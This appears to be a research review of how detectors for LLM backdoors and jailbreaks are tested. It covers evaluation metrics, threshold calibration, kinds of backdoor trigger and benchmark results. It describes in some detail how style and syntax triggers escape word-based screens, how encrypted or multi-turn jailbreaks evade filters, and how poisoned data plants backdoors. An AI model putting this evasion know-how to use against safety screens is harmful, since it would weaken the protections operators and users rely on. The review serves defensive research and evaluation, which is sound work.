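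The same gap appears in backdoor tests. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a visual trigger redirects the written reasoning towards a wrong answer. One baseline was a separate vision-language model that judged the reasoning. Against one of the backdoors, this judge had an AUROC of 0.915 on each of two sets of questions. At a target false positive rate of 5%, it caught 15.6% of the successful attacks on one set and 37.7% on the other.

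Many researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, usually 5% or 1%. This is closer to what an operator needs, but the result applies only at the chosen rate. MTK on Llama 3 caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across the twelve jailbreak families at a 5% false positive rate, and 17.4% at 1%. A 5% rate is high for a busy service, since it would mean about 50,000 false alarms in the million prompts above.

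AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over the range of detection rates. It gives more weight to the prompts with the highest scores, which are the ones a strict screen would flag. Its chance level is roughly the share of attacks in the test set, so results from sets with different shares are hard to compare. Abbasi and colleagues calculated it for one detector at different attack shares and got 0.232 with 2% attacks and 0.523 with 10%. A score of 0.523 is about five times the chance level on a set with 10% attacks, but it would be close to chance in most of the UniGuardian tests, where about half the prompts are attacks.

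### Screens that answer only yes or no

AUROC needs scores that put prompts in order, but some screens give only a verdict. A researcher can still calculate it by treating "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Take one random attack and one random harmless prompt, and write TPR for the detection rate and TNR for the true negative rate, the share of harmless prompts that the screen passes. The screen ranks the pair correctly if it flags the attack and passes the harmless prompt, which has probability TPR × TNR. If it gives both prompts the same verdict, the pair is a tie and counts as half. So

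AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½ [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A screen that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, which average to 0.5. A screen that flags nothing also gets 0.5, and so does a coin toss. The first two are very different failures for an operator, since flagging everything shuts the service down and flagging nothing leaves it unprotected.

This affects how to read the comparison by Lin and colleagues, who point out the formula themselves. In their backdoor tests with the trigger "cf", Prompt Guard's AUROC was exactly 0.5000 on all three datasets. The classifier's probabilities would rarely produce that score three times, so the researchers probably scored its yes-or-no verdicts. If so, the result shows that Prompt Guard failed at its standard threshold, but not whether its probabilities contained a useful signal.

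The formula can also give a good screen a low score. A screen that caught half of all attacks with no false alarms would get an AUROC of only 0.75. UniGuardian's AUROC, however, comes from a continuous score and covers every threshold. Comparing the two AUROCs in one table is somewhat unfair to both kinds of screen. Reporting the detection and false positive rates of the yes-or-no screens would be more useful.

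### Where the threshold comes from

To hold false positives at 5%, a tester normally scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold just above the lowest 95% of the scores. This step, called calibration, works only if those prompts resemble the harmless prompts the screen will later receive.

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran it on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users. The threshold was meant to allow 5% false positives, but on harmless ToxicChat prompts it produced 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the target model. For Llama 2, this threshold caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged across attack families, with a false positive rate of 23.6% on ToxicChat. When they calibrated on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and average detection to 57.0%. Testing only on Dolly would have made the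 screen look far better than it was likely to be in service.

Some tests choose the threshold using the same harmless examples that they use to measure false positives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, does this for its detection rates at 1% false positives. This favours the detectors, as the study acknowledges, because an operator has to pick the threshold before seeing the traffic.

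A more careful procedure sets the threshold on separate clean data and allows for the size of that set. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use it for a detector of backdoors in GUI agents, models that operate a phone or computer by reading screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. They sort the scores of n clean steps from lowest to highest and take the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

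where α is the target false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags a new step only if its score is higher. If the position is larger than n, the clean set is too small and the detector can never raise an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean steps by this rule, and the 0.05% rate in the example above would need at least 1,999.

The procedure keeps the false positive rate at or below the target on average if new steps come from the same source as the clean ones. A single calibration can still exceed the target. Across 20 random splits of their data, Kou and colleagues' worst result at the 1% target was 7 false alarms in 298 clean steps, or 2.3%.

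Coarse scores cause a different problem. SCALE-UP, an older detector adapted for comparison, can give only a few different scores. So many clean steps got the top score that the threshold ended up there too. No step could score above it, so SCALE-UP never raised an alarm. Its detection rate of zero may reflect the coarse scale more than the underlying signal.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to confirm. Finding no false positives in a few hundred harmless prompts is weak evidence about how a detector will perform on a service that handles millions. One detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues caught 76% of attacks and flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but with so few sessions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

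A detector's score can also depend on the random seed. MTK draws its stored examples at random, and its published code fixes a seed for each target model. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with about 50 seeds and ranked the runs by mean AUROC. The published seed ranked first for three target models and second for the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about why, but a single run with the published seed clearly makes MTK look better than it typically does.

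### Which attacks count

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts and 400 of them work on the unprotected target model. The screen flags 380 of those 400, and 60 of the 600 that failed. The detection rate is 95% if only successful attacks count and 44% if every attempt counts. The tester could also treat failed attacks as harmless and count the 60 flags on them as false positives.

Lin and colleagues drop failed attacks from their tests, and Zhang and colleagues count only successful hijacks. This makes sense for a screen that looks for a change in the model's behaviour, because a trigger that does nothing leaves no change to find. Tehabsim and colleagues count every attack prompt, which suits an operator who wants to know about attempts and keeps the test set the same for every target model. When only successes count, a model that resists the easy attacks leaves its screen with a different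 and possibly harder test set.

The rule for labeling failed attacks can determine whether a detector seems to work at all. Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 on a benchmark it had not trained on. Its AUROC for telling successful attacks from ordinary sessions was 0.473, slightly below chance. When they counted failed attacks as harmless too, the AUROC rose to 0.626. It rose because the detector gave failed attacks low scores, which count as correct under this rule, even though the detector was no better at telling successful attacks from ordinary sessions.

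In the IDEA study, Kou and colleagues count a step as a positive only if the trigger is on the screen and the agent carries out the attacker's action, so a failed attack does not count as a positive. The detector assumes that an uncompromised agent clicks where its instruction tells it to. When a step looks unusual, the detector tries other instructions and measures how far the model's internal state moves. It then blurs parts of the screenshot and measures again. It raises an alarm if the instruction has unusually little influence or one part of the screen has unusually much.

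After IDEA was developed on five kinds of backdoor, a new backdoor was trained with a faint noise pattern across the whole screen as its trigger. The training code shrank large screenshots to a maximum size, but the first test run did not. In that run, the trigger had no effect on the agent in any of the 1,000 steps. Because there were no successful attacks to detect, the detection rate was zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the AUROC was undefined too.

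IDEA still flagged 73 of the 1,000 steps. If the researchers had counted every triggered screenshot as an attack, they would have reported a detection rate of 7.3%, and a mistake in the setup would have looked like a failure of the detector. Another warning sign was that the agent succeeded on only 60% of clean steps, compared with about 90% in an earlier check.

They repeated the run with the resizing restored. Beforehand, they wrote down that they would look at the detection scores only if the attack worked in at least 80% of the steps. It worked in 989 of 1,000 steps, and IDEA caught 97.5% of those with a false positive rate of 0.9%. So a test of a backdoor screen should report how often the trigger worked without the screen.

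For an agent, success can be easy to define. One of the IDEA backdoors makes the agent click an icon. Counting only clicks very close to the target point gives 908 successes, while counting any click on the icon gives 997. The detection rate barely changes, from 96.2% to 96.1%.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge from the HarmBench benchmark had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of giving help that someone could act on. The sample is small, and fewer answers will always meet a stricter standard, but the gap was large enough that the researchers did not treat a detected prompt as a prevented harm.

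The judge matters even more for the attack success rate with the screen in place. That rate also falls whenever the target model refuses. Wang and colleagues separately report the share of attacks that get past the screen.

### Combining results across settings

Most papers test a screen in several attack settings and then summarise the results. The way they summarise them can change which screen ranks highest. In this invented example, the percentages are detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

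| | Screen A | Screen B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix jailbreak | 99% | 80% |
| Role-play jailbreak | 98% | 79% |
| Single-word trigger | 97% | 78% |
| Style trigger | 30% | 75% |
| Mean | 81% | 78% |
| Worst case | 30% | 75% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Screen A has the better mean and average rank, but Screen B has the better worst case. The plain mean weights all four attacks equally, as if they were equally common. If style triggers made up more than about 30% of attacks, Screen B would catch more attacks overall.

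An attacker who knows that a screen is weak against style triggers can use them every time, so the worst case is the better guide to security. If attackers can also retry, the rate per attempt understates the risk. However, the worst case depends on which settings the tester included, and adding more can lower the worst-case detection rate but never raise it. Small samples can also distort it. One jailbreak family used by Tehabsim and colleagues has only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changes its detection rate by about five percentage points.

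Their results suggest that weak spots like Screen A's are common. They tested four screens that read the target model's internals, each on four target models. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 screen-model pairs had at least one sizeable jailbreak family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

Kou and colleagues report both mean and worst-case detection rates. Over the five backdoors used in development, IDEA's were 97.2% and 89.8% at a 1% target, and the runner-up's were 89.4% and 58.0%. But they chose IDEA's final formula after seeing results on those five, so two later tests are better evidence. One used the noise pattern, and the other put a familiar backdoor into a larger model. They compared IDEA with three simpler scores: the distance of the model's internal state from its clean average, an earlier version of IDEA's formula, and the effect of blurring alone. The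 means and ranks below are calculated from their detection rates.

| | New trigger | Larger model | Mean | Worst case | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDEA | 97.5% | 88.3% | 93% | 88.3% | 2.5 |
| Distance from clean average | 99.8% | 30.1% | 65% | 30.1% | 2 |
| Earlier formula | 22.8% | 94.8% | 59% | 22.8% | 2.5 |
| Blurring alone | 98.5% | 11.6% | 55% | 11.6% | 3 |

IDEA ranks first on neither test but has by far the best mean and worst case. The distance score has a better average rank, even though it missed about 70% of the attacks on the larger model. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so IDEA's two-point deficit on the new trigger counts against it as much as a far larger one would. Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Without the blurring score, which has the lowest mean, the other three would tie with an average rank of 2.

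## Which backdoor attacks are used as tests, and what do they reveal about a screen?

To test a screen against backdoors, researchers plant them in a model. They choose a trigger, the behaviour it should cause, and a method of putting that behaviour into the model. All three choices affect how hard the backdoor is to catch, so a high detection rate may only mean that this one was easy.

### What the trigger looks like

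The simplest trigger is a rare word such as "cf" or "mn", which the attacker inserts at a random place in the prompt. Papers usually call this attack BadNets, after an earlier attack on image classifiers. In AddSent, also called InsertSent, the attacker inserts a fixed sentence instead. Other attackers rewrite the whole text in a particular sentence structure or in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. Zhou and colleagues also list triggers made only of changed punctuation and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. A screen that checks each message separately would process only part of a multi-turn trigger at a time.

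Some triggers have several parts spread over one prompt. If the backdoor activates only when all the parts are present, a screen that masks words can stop it by masking any one of them. If any single part is enough, the screen has to mask them all.

An attack called EP modifies the embedding layer by changing the embedding of a single trigger word. The prompt still contains that word, so a text-only screen has the same evidence as with BadNets.

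| Trigger | Cue it leaves | Cue it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | A token that makes the text less predictable | Harmful wording |
| Fixed sentence | The same out-of-place sentence in many prompts | A single odd word |
| Sentence structure | A structure that is rare in that kind of text | Any fixed word or phrase |
| Writing style | Unusual wording throughout | A short passage to delete or mask |
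| Several parts | Several odd words or phrases | One place that always disarms the backdoor, if any part is enough |
| Embedding change | Altered weights or internal states | All evidence in the text, if the attacker adds a vector directly |

### What the trigger does and how it got there

In most of the older tests, the trigger flips a label, for example from negative to positive. Tests on LLMs also use triggers that make the model refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

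A planted refusal is nearly the same text every time, which makes it easier to detect by comparing outputs. Harmful answers vary, but a screen can detect the attack from the harmful request itself, so testers also need to run the same requests without the trigger, as in the BEAT tests.

Most attackers in these tests poison the training data, and some edit the model's weights directly. Others leave the model unchanged and put poisoned reasoning examples in the prompt, where a screen can read the whole attack. This last method is arguably closer to prompt injection than to a planted backdoor.

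### ONION against inserted words

ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable. Qi and colleagues first tested it on two older kinds of text classifier, BiLSTM and BERT, against five attacks. It cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by only about one point.

The average combines results that vary widely by trigger. The reduction was 38 points for a fixed sentence, 49 for rare words in the BadNets attack and 78 for words of medium frequency. Oddly, a method for finding unusual words did better against the more common ones. It did worst against the fixed sentence, probably because no single word in it stands out.

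Qi and colleagues also break down their results for BERT on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, with one rare word as the trigger. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered reviews. The attack still succeeded on 18% of those 690, compared with 100% of the 222 that kept the trigger. Some of the 18% are probably ordinary mistakes, since the model also mislabelled about one clean review in eleven.

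ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. This hardly matters for a cleaning method, because the model can usually still classify a review with a word missing. But if an operator used the same threshold for a screen and blocked every prompt that ONION would change, the screen would catch 78% of the triggered reviews and block 29% of the clean ones.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested ONION as a screen for a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at a 5% false positive rate. On SST-2, 49% of attacks with a rare-word trigger got past the screen and produced the attacker's label, as did 93% of attacks with a fixed-sentence trigger. On TREC, a set of short questions, the rare-word figure was 6%. How well ONION catches the same kind of trigger can therefore depend on the text around it.

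Long texts are especially difficult to screen. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not stop the attacks on IMDB, whose film reviews average 232 words, compared with 19 words for texts in SST-2. This is consistent with ONION's dilution problem.

### Triggers without an odd word

In 2021, much of the group behind ONION published two attacks that don't insert text. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing model rewrites each text to start with a subordinate clause, followed by a subject and a predicate. For example, a sentence saying there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

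The table gives their attack success rates on BERT, first with no defence and then with ONION in place.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare words | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 52.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 81.3% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 36.6% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% → 98.0% | 99.2% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

ONION had almost no effect on the structure trigger because there was no odd word to find. The rewritten reviews were more predictable than the originals, with an average perplexity of 187 compared with 224. This may be partly because the researchers used GPT-2 to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity when they made the poisoned training examples. ONION also uses GPT-2 to look for high perplexity.

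Human inspectors did no better. Annotators checked 160 normal reviews and 40 triggered ones for signs of machine editing. Their F1 for finding the triggered reviews was 87% when the trigger was a fixed sentence, 73% when it was a rare word and 10% when it was the sentence structure. The original reviews averaged 3.5 grammar errors, though, so an awkward paraphrase would not stand out much. It might be easier to spot in carefully edited text.

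The researchers chose a sentence structure for the trigger that only 0.01% of the SST-2 training reviews had, because a rare structure makes a more reliable trigger. A screen could flag it by parsing each prompt and comparing its structure with those normal for film reviews. In a service with more varied text, many harmless sentences start with "when" or "if", so the same check would probably cause many false alarms.

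Qi and colleagues tested two defences that rewrite the text. Translating each review into Chinese and back lowered the success rate of the structure trigger on BERT only from 98% to 92%. Paraphrasing every review into a very common structure lowered it to 62%, but also lowered the accuracy of an untampered BERT from 92% to 82%. They designed the second defence specifically against the structure trigger, and they consider both too damaging to be practical.

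In the other attack, the trigger is a writing style. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, tested five styles, including the Bible, Shakespeare and tweets, and picked the one that the target model could most easily tell from normal text. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, even with a defence in place. The researchers also added a training objective that taught the model to recognise the style. An attacker who only publishes a poisoned dataset could not do this, so the result applies best to an attacker who trains and releases the model.

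*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) proposes a detector for triggers based on sentence structure. According to the paper, no earlier defence was known to handle them.

### OpenBackdoor's attempt at common rules

By 2022, researchers were testing attacks under such different assumptions that their results were hard to compare. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defences. The paper distinguishes between attackers who release a poisoned dataset, those who release a general-purpose model, and those who release a model already trained for one task. Users may inspect a released dataset, but an attacker who releases a model can keep the poisoned data private.

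They also recommend checking the triggered text itself. Their measurements on SST-2 show how much each kind of trigger changes a review:

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity in meaning to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | +413 | +0.74 | 93 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 84 |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66 |
| Writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59 |

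The style trigger raises perplexity more than half as much as a rare word does. ONION can't make much use of this increase, because the unusual wording runs through the whole text and deleting one word barely lowers perplexity. A simple filter on the perplexity of the whole prompt might do better.

The last column raises a problem with using these attacks as tests. If a paraphrase makes a negative review vague or positive, even a model without a backdoor may label it positive. The tester would then count a successful attack although the backdoor did nothing, and would wrongly fault a screen that let the review through. Running the triggered reviews through a model without a backdoor would show how often this happens. Cui and colleagues argue that most earlier work neglected this problem and so overestimated how well its attacks worked. They also found that long texts and further training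 on large clean datasets strongly affect how often a trigger works.

### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests from small classifiers to LLMs that write free text. It covers eight attacks and more than 200 experiments, on models ranging from GPT-2 to versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data. BadNets uses a made-up word as its trigger, VPI uses a phrase that names a topic, and Sleeper uses a phrase that gives the current year. MTBA inserts one of these three triggers at random, and CTBA inserts all three in separate places. BadEdit edits the model's weights, BadChain puts poisoned reasoning examples in the prompt, and TA² adds a vector to the model's hidden activations. Depending on the task, the trigger makes the model mislabel a review, change the tone of its answer, refuse a harmless request,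 answer a harmful one, write toxic or biased text, or get a maths problem wrong.

Not all of these attacks make good tests for a screen. When Sleeper was meant to change the tone of an answer, it worked in only 5% to 13% of cases with no defence in place, which leaves few successful attacks to detect. BadEdit made GPT-2 give the attacker's label to 99.5% of triggered film reviews, but Llama 3 8B gave that label to only 61% of reviews with the trigger and 48% without it.

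The choice of target model matters just as much when the trigger unlocks harmful answers. Averaged over the five data-poisoning attacks, Llama 2 13B answered about 10% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90% with it, which gives a screen like BEAT a large change to detect. Mistral 7B already answered 84% of such requests before poisoning. After poisoning, it answered 58% without the trigger and 89% with it, so a screen that depends on reliable refusals has a much smaller change to detect.

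BadChain worked better on more capable models. On a set of school maths problems, it produced the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted 9% of the time with Llama 2 7B and 84% of the time with Llama 3 70B. All eight worked examples in the prompt contained the trigger. The larger model's accuracy, which the benchmark labels "clean accuracy", fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. If this figure comes from questions without the trigger, the planted behaviour was active even when the trigger was absent, and any user would have noticed it.

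### The seven defences in BackdoorLLM

Only one of the benchmark's seven defences is an input screen, for which Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decide whether an input contained a backdoor trigger. They tested it on refusal and jailbreak backdoors, and report that it struggled to detect triggered prompts in the refusal task. The prompts in that task are harmless apart from the trigger, whereas in the jailbreak task GPT-4 could flag the harmful request without noticing the trigger.

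It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was given the answer as well as the input. Li and colleagues call the check "response-level", although its task was to classify the input. If GPT-4 was given both, an apology in reply to a harmless question should have been a strong clue.

The other six defences change the model or how it writes its answer. The table shows how often, on average, the five data-poisoning attacks on Llama 2 7B still succeeded.

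| Defence | What it changes | Planted refusal | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | Weights | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (less precise weights) | Weights | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | Weights | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| Temperature search | Randomness of the answer | 18.0% | 83.6% |
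| CleanGen (replacing suspicious output tokens) | The answer as the model writes it | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The benchmark's jailbreak results put the rate of harmful answers with no defence at 84.2%, but its defence table gives 96.1%. The five values behind the 96.1% average are identical to the paper's results for flipped sentiment labels, so they are probably in the wrong table. Compared with 84.2%, only CleanGen clearly reduced harmful answers, and the other five defences changed the rate by less than two points.

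Li and colleagues suggest that planted refusals are easier to remove because the trigger always leads to the same output. They warn that a good result on refusals may give "a false sense of security." The temperature that worked best against planted refusals was 3.0, which usually makes a model's text incoherent, so the refusals may have disappeared along with the useful answers.

### How researchers build a test set

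For a simple classification task, a typical test has four steps:

1. The researchers add the trigger to a share of the training examples, called the poison rate, and give those examples the attacker's label.
2. They train the model and check that its accuracy on clean text is close to that of an untampered model. A backdoor that ruins normal performance would be easy to notice.
3. They add the trigger to test examples that do not already have the attacker's label, and measure how often it works with no screen in place.
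4. They mix triggered and clean prompts and run the screen.

Skipping the condition in step 3 makes an attack look stronger than it is. In BackdoorLLM's film-review task, the untampered Llama 2 7B had an "attack success rate" of 52%, presumably because about half of the reviews already had the label the attacker wanted.

Liu and Zou report that their backdoored models were 84% to 97% accurate on clean text and that the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. Each run had 200 clean prompts and 300 triggered ones, so attacks were far more common than they would be in a real service.

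Poison rates are often high. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues chose the rates that made the attack most successful while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, which were 20% to 30%. At 20%, an attacker would have to alter about 1,400 of the 6,920 training reviews in SST-2, or about 21,600 articles in AG News. BackdoorLLM used a rate of 50% for its jailbreak backdoors, with 400 triggered examples and 400 clean ones.

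Backdoor attacks can work with few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents at every model size they tried. In BackdoorLLM, cutting the number of triggered examples from 400 to 100 lowered the success rate of BadNets only from 87.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six prompts in a test set of 120. BadEdit used 13 to 23 examples, although it worked poorly on the newer models. Since the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data, test results should include both.

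Whether a 10% or 20% poisoning rate is realistic depends on the attacker. Someone who trains a model in private and then publishes it can poison as much of the data as they like. The same rate is hard to justify for someone who plants documents on the public web in the hope that a developer collects them. Papers often use the same setup without making this distinction. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, from November 2026, still poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, using rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* as triggers.

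The poison rate does not affect a screen that uses only the text, such as ONION, which gives a prompt the same score however the attacker trained the model. For a screen that measures the model's reaction, heavy poisoning may make the test too easy, because a model trained on thousands of triggered examples is likely to react strongly and consistently. A lightly poisoned model could give a weaker signal.

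The choice of trigger is harder to justify. Attackers don't have to use inserted text such as "cf", and results for attacks triggered by sentence structure and style have been public since 2021. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes both, but many tests of screens still rely mainly on inserted text. A high score on those tests is good evidence that a screen can find inserted text, but weak evidence that it can detect other attacks.

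### Asking the model to explain itself

Liu and Zou's own screen, Groundedness Drift, does not look for the trigger. It works with LLMs that sort text into categories and can give a reason for their choice. The operator asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then checks whether the summary has much in common with the input. The score is

D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. G_tfidf is the highest similarity between the summary and any one clause of the input, with more weight given to distinctive words. A high score means the summary has little connection to the text.

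Suppose a review complains that the plot drags and the jokes fall flat, but a trigger makes the model label it positive. If the model explains that the film is enjoyable and well acted, none of the explanation's content words occur in the review, so D is 1. If an untampered model labels the review negative and mentions the dragging plot and flat jokes, D is close to 0.

The operator needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities and no example of the trigger. Liu and Zou set a separate threshold for each label, using 256 clean examples. They tested 40 combinations of two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four attacks. In 39 of them, fewer than 10% of the triggered prompts got past the screen and produced the attacker's label, and the false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. In the remaining combination, Qwen on news articles with a trigger sentence designed to blend in,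 50% did. The same attack succeeded 1% of the time against the screen with Mistral.

These are strong results, but the comparison with other screens is less informative. BBCaL, a screen that edits the input and checks whether the label changes, had an AUROC of only 0.24 on film reviews with a fixed trigger sentence, which means it usually ranked clean reviews as more suspicious than triggered ones. Its scores were also so coarse that it flagged almost nothing at the chosen threshold. All four attacks insert words or sentences, and Liu and Zou did not test triggers based on style or structure. Groundedness Drift might well catch those too, since it examines the explanation.

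The screen depends on the attacker having trained only the model's labels, not its explanations. When Liu and Zou also trained Qwen to give convincing explanations on news articles, the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the attack. They then added a second stage, which asks the model to quote its evidence, then classifies the quotes and other parts of the article separately. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67 but needed up to 12 queries per prompt. At a 10% false positive rate, 46% to 63% of triggered prompts still got through with the attacker's label.

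## Which jailbreak prompts are used as tests, and how many do screens catch?

To test a screen against jailbreaks, researchers usually take a list of harmful requests, disguise each one with an attack method and send the results to an ordinary safety-trained model. The model doesn't need to be tampered with first. A screen's catch rate can depend heavily on the disguise, so the same screen may catch nearly every prompt from one method and almost none from another.

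### What each kind of jailbreak leaves in the text

Xin and colleagues sort jailbreak methods into five families: optimised strings, prompts written by another LLM, obfuscation, code or tool framing, and conversations over many turns.

Optimised strings come from an automatic search that keeps changes making the model more likely to comply. GCG, the best-known method, produces a gibberish suffix. AutoDAN searches over sentences and word choices to produce readable text, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag. A third method, which Xin and colleagues call Adaptive, combines a template with a searched suffix. It adapts to the target model but not to any screen. The template is much the same in every prompt, so it can help a screen identify the attack.

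PAIR and TAP use one LLM to write and revise prompts for another. TAP tries several versions at once and drops the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The prompts are fluent and tend to give a respectable excuse for the request. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, the user claims to be a journalist who needs a realistic sample of a body-shaming campaign for an article. The request is still in plain words, so a harm classifier can read it. AdvPrompter disguises the request even less, since it only adds a short readable phrase, such as "as part of a lecture".

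Obfuscation methods disguise the request itself. DeepInception places it inside nested stories, ReNeLLM rewords it and embeds it in a task such as filling in a table, and DrAttack splits it into pieces. Translating the request into a language that safety training barely covers can also disguise it. The harmful words may be missing or scattered, but the prompt often has an elaborate structure that few ordinary users would use.

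CodeChameleon, the main example of code framing, encrypts a request and presents it as a programming task that includes a decryption function. This leaves almost no readable text in which a harm classifier could detect the request. The scrambled text is conspicuous, but a screen that flagged every prompt like this would also block many ordinary programming questions.

Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation in which each message can look harmless on its own. It begins with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful one by referring back to the model's answers.

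### Where the prompts come from

Many of these tests use AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which consist mainly of harmful requests that researchers then disguise to make jailbreak prompts. JailbreakHub instead contains complete jailbreak prompts that people have used in practice.

A collection's size can be misleading. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled from 48 sources, has 445,752 entries labelled as jailbreaks, but some are undisguised harmful requests. A separate label marks the entries that use an evasion tactic. Hong and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests in their main experiment.

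The older collections overlap a good deal. Xin and colleagues merged five of them, removed requests that were close in meaning, and had 417 left. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *TeleAI-Safety* and ended up with 342. They also filtered for other problems, dropping requests that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 did not consistently refuse, because an answer to one of those is weak evidence that a jailbreak worked. They removed requests that already contained role play, and tried to avoid harmless questions that someone had made "harmful" by adding a word like "illegally".

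Test sets of jailbreaks found in use also contain near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from a JailbreakHub set that combines jailbreak texts with forbidden questions. Many of these prompts probably share a jailbreak text with others in the sample, and a screen that recognises the text is credited with a catch each time it appears.

Another problem is that older attacks often fail on newer models. Without a screen, Llama 3 8B gave those 1,000 prompts a fully harmful answer only 7.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna 7B, a model from 2023, but only 4% on Llama 3.1 and 3% on Qwen 2.5, though it still worked 45% of the time on DeepSeek-R1. When a screen is tested on old attacks, most of the prompts it blocks may be ones the model would have refused anyway.

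Meta's Prompt Guard may also have been trained on some of the test prompts. Meta released it in July 2024, after most of the attacks in these studies had become public. In Wang and colleagues' test, it blocked all 1,000 JailbreakHub prompts and every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, a method that mutates human-written templates, but it let through 94% of the DrAttack prompts. Training on similar templates could explain this difference, but human-written jailbreaks may also just be more obvious. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the test prompts overlapped with the training data.

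### Xin and colleagues' test of the whole pipeline

Xin and colleagues used the harmful prompt from each of their 417 prompt pairs to test ten attacks. They ran nine of the attacks on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a smaller selection on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They ran the tenth, Crescendo, only on the two GPT-4 models.

The study tested six filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, GradSafe, InjecGuard (a prompt-injection detector trained to raise fewer false alarms) and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was asked whether a text described harmful behaviour. GradSafe checks only prompts, but the other five checked both the prompt and the model's answer.

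They report three rates, each as a share of all harmful prompts:

- Detection at input is the share of prompts that the filter flags.
- Detection at output is the share of answers that the filter flags.
- The pass rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags at neither stage.

An attack counts as having passed even if the model refuses, as long as the filter flags neither the prompt nor the refusal. The charts for Mistral 7B also show how many attacks passed and got a harmful answer, which is closer to what an operator cares about.

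| Mistral 7B | Flagged at input | Flagged at output | Passed both checks | Passed and got a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP, OpenAI filter | 71% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| CodeChameleon, OpenAI filter | 3% | 36% | 64% | 13% |
| TAP, Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 8% | 8% |
| CodeChameleon, Llama Guard | 43% | 74% | 20% | 1% |

CodeChameleon got past the OpenAI filter more than twice as often as TAP, but without a filter it succeeded on only 42% of requests, compared with 98% for TAP. The encryption that hides a request from the filter can also prevent a small model from understanding it.

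The table also shows how much each check contributed. With the OpenAI filter, 29% of TAP prompts got past the input check and 28% got past both checks, so checking the answers added almost nothing. The same filter's input check caught very few CodeChameleon prompts, and its output check made almost all the catches. Llama Guard let 57% of CodeChameleon prompts past its input check and 20% past both, so the 20% figure is a poor measure of how well it screens inputs.

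Some other rows in the paper's results cannot be right. The three rates have to satisfy

1 − input − output ≤ pass ≤ 1 − max(input, output)

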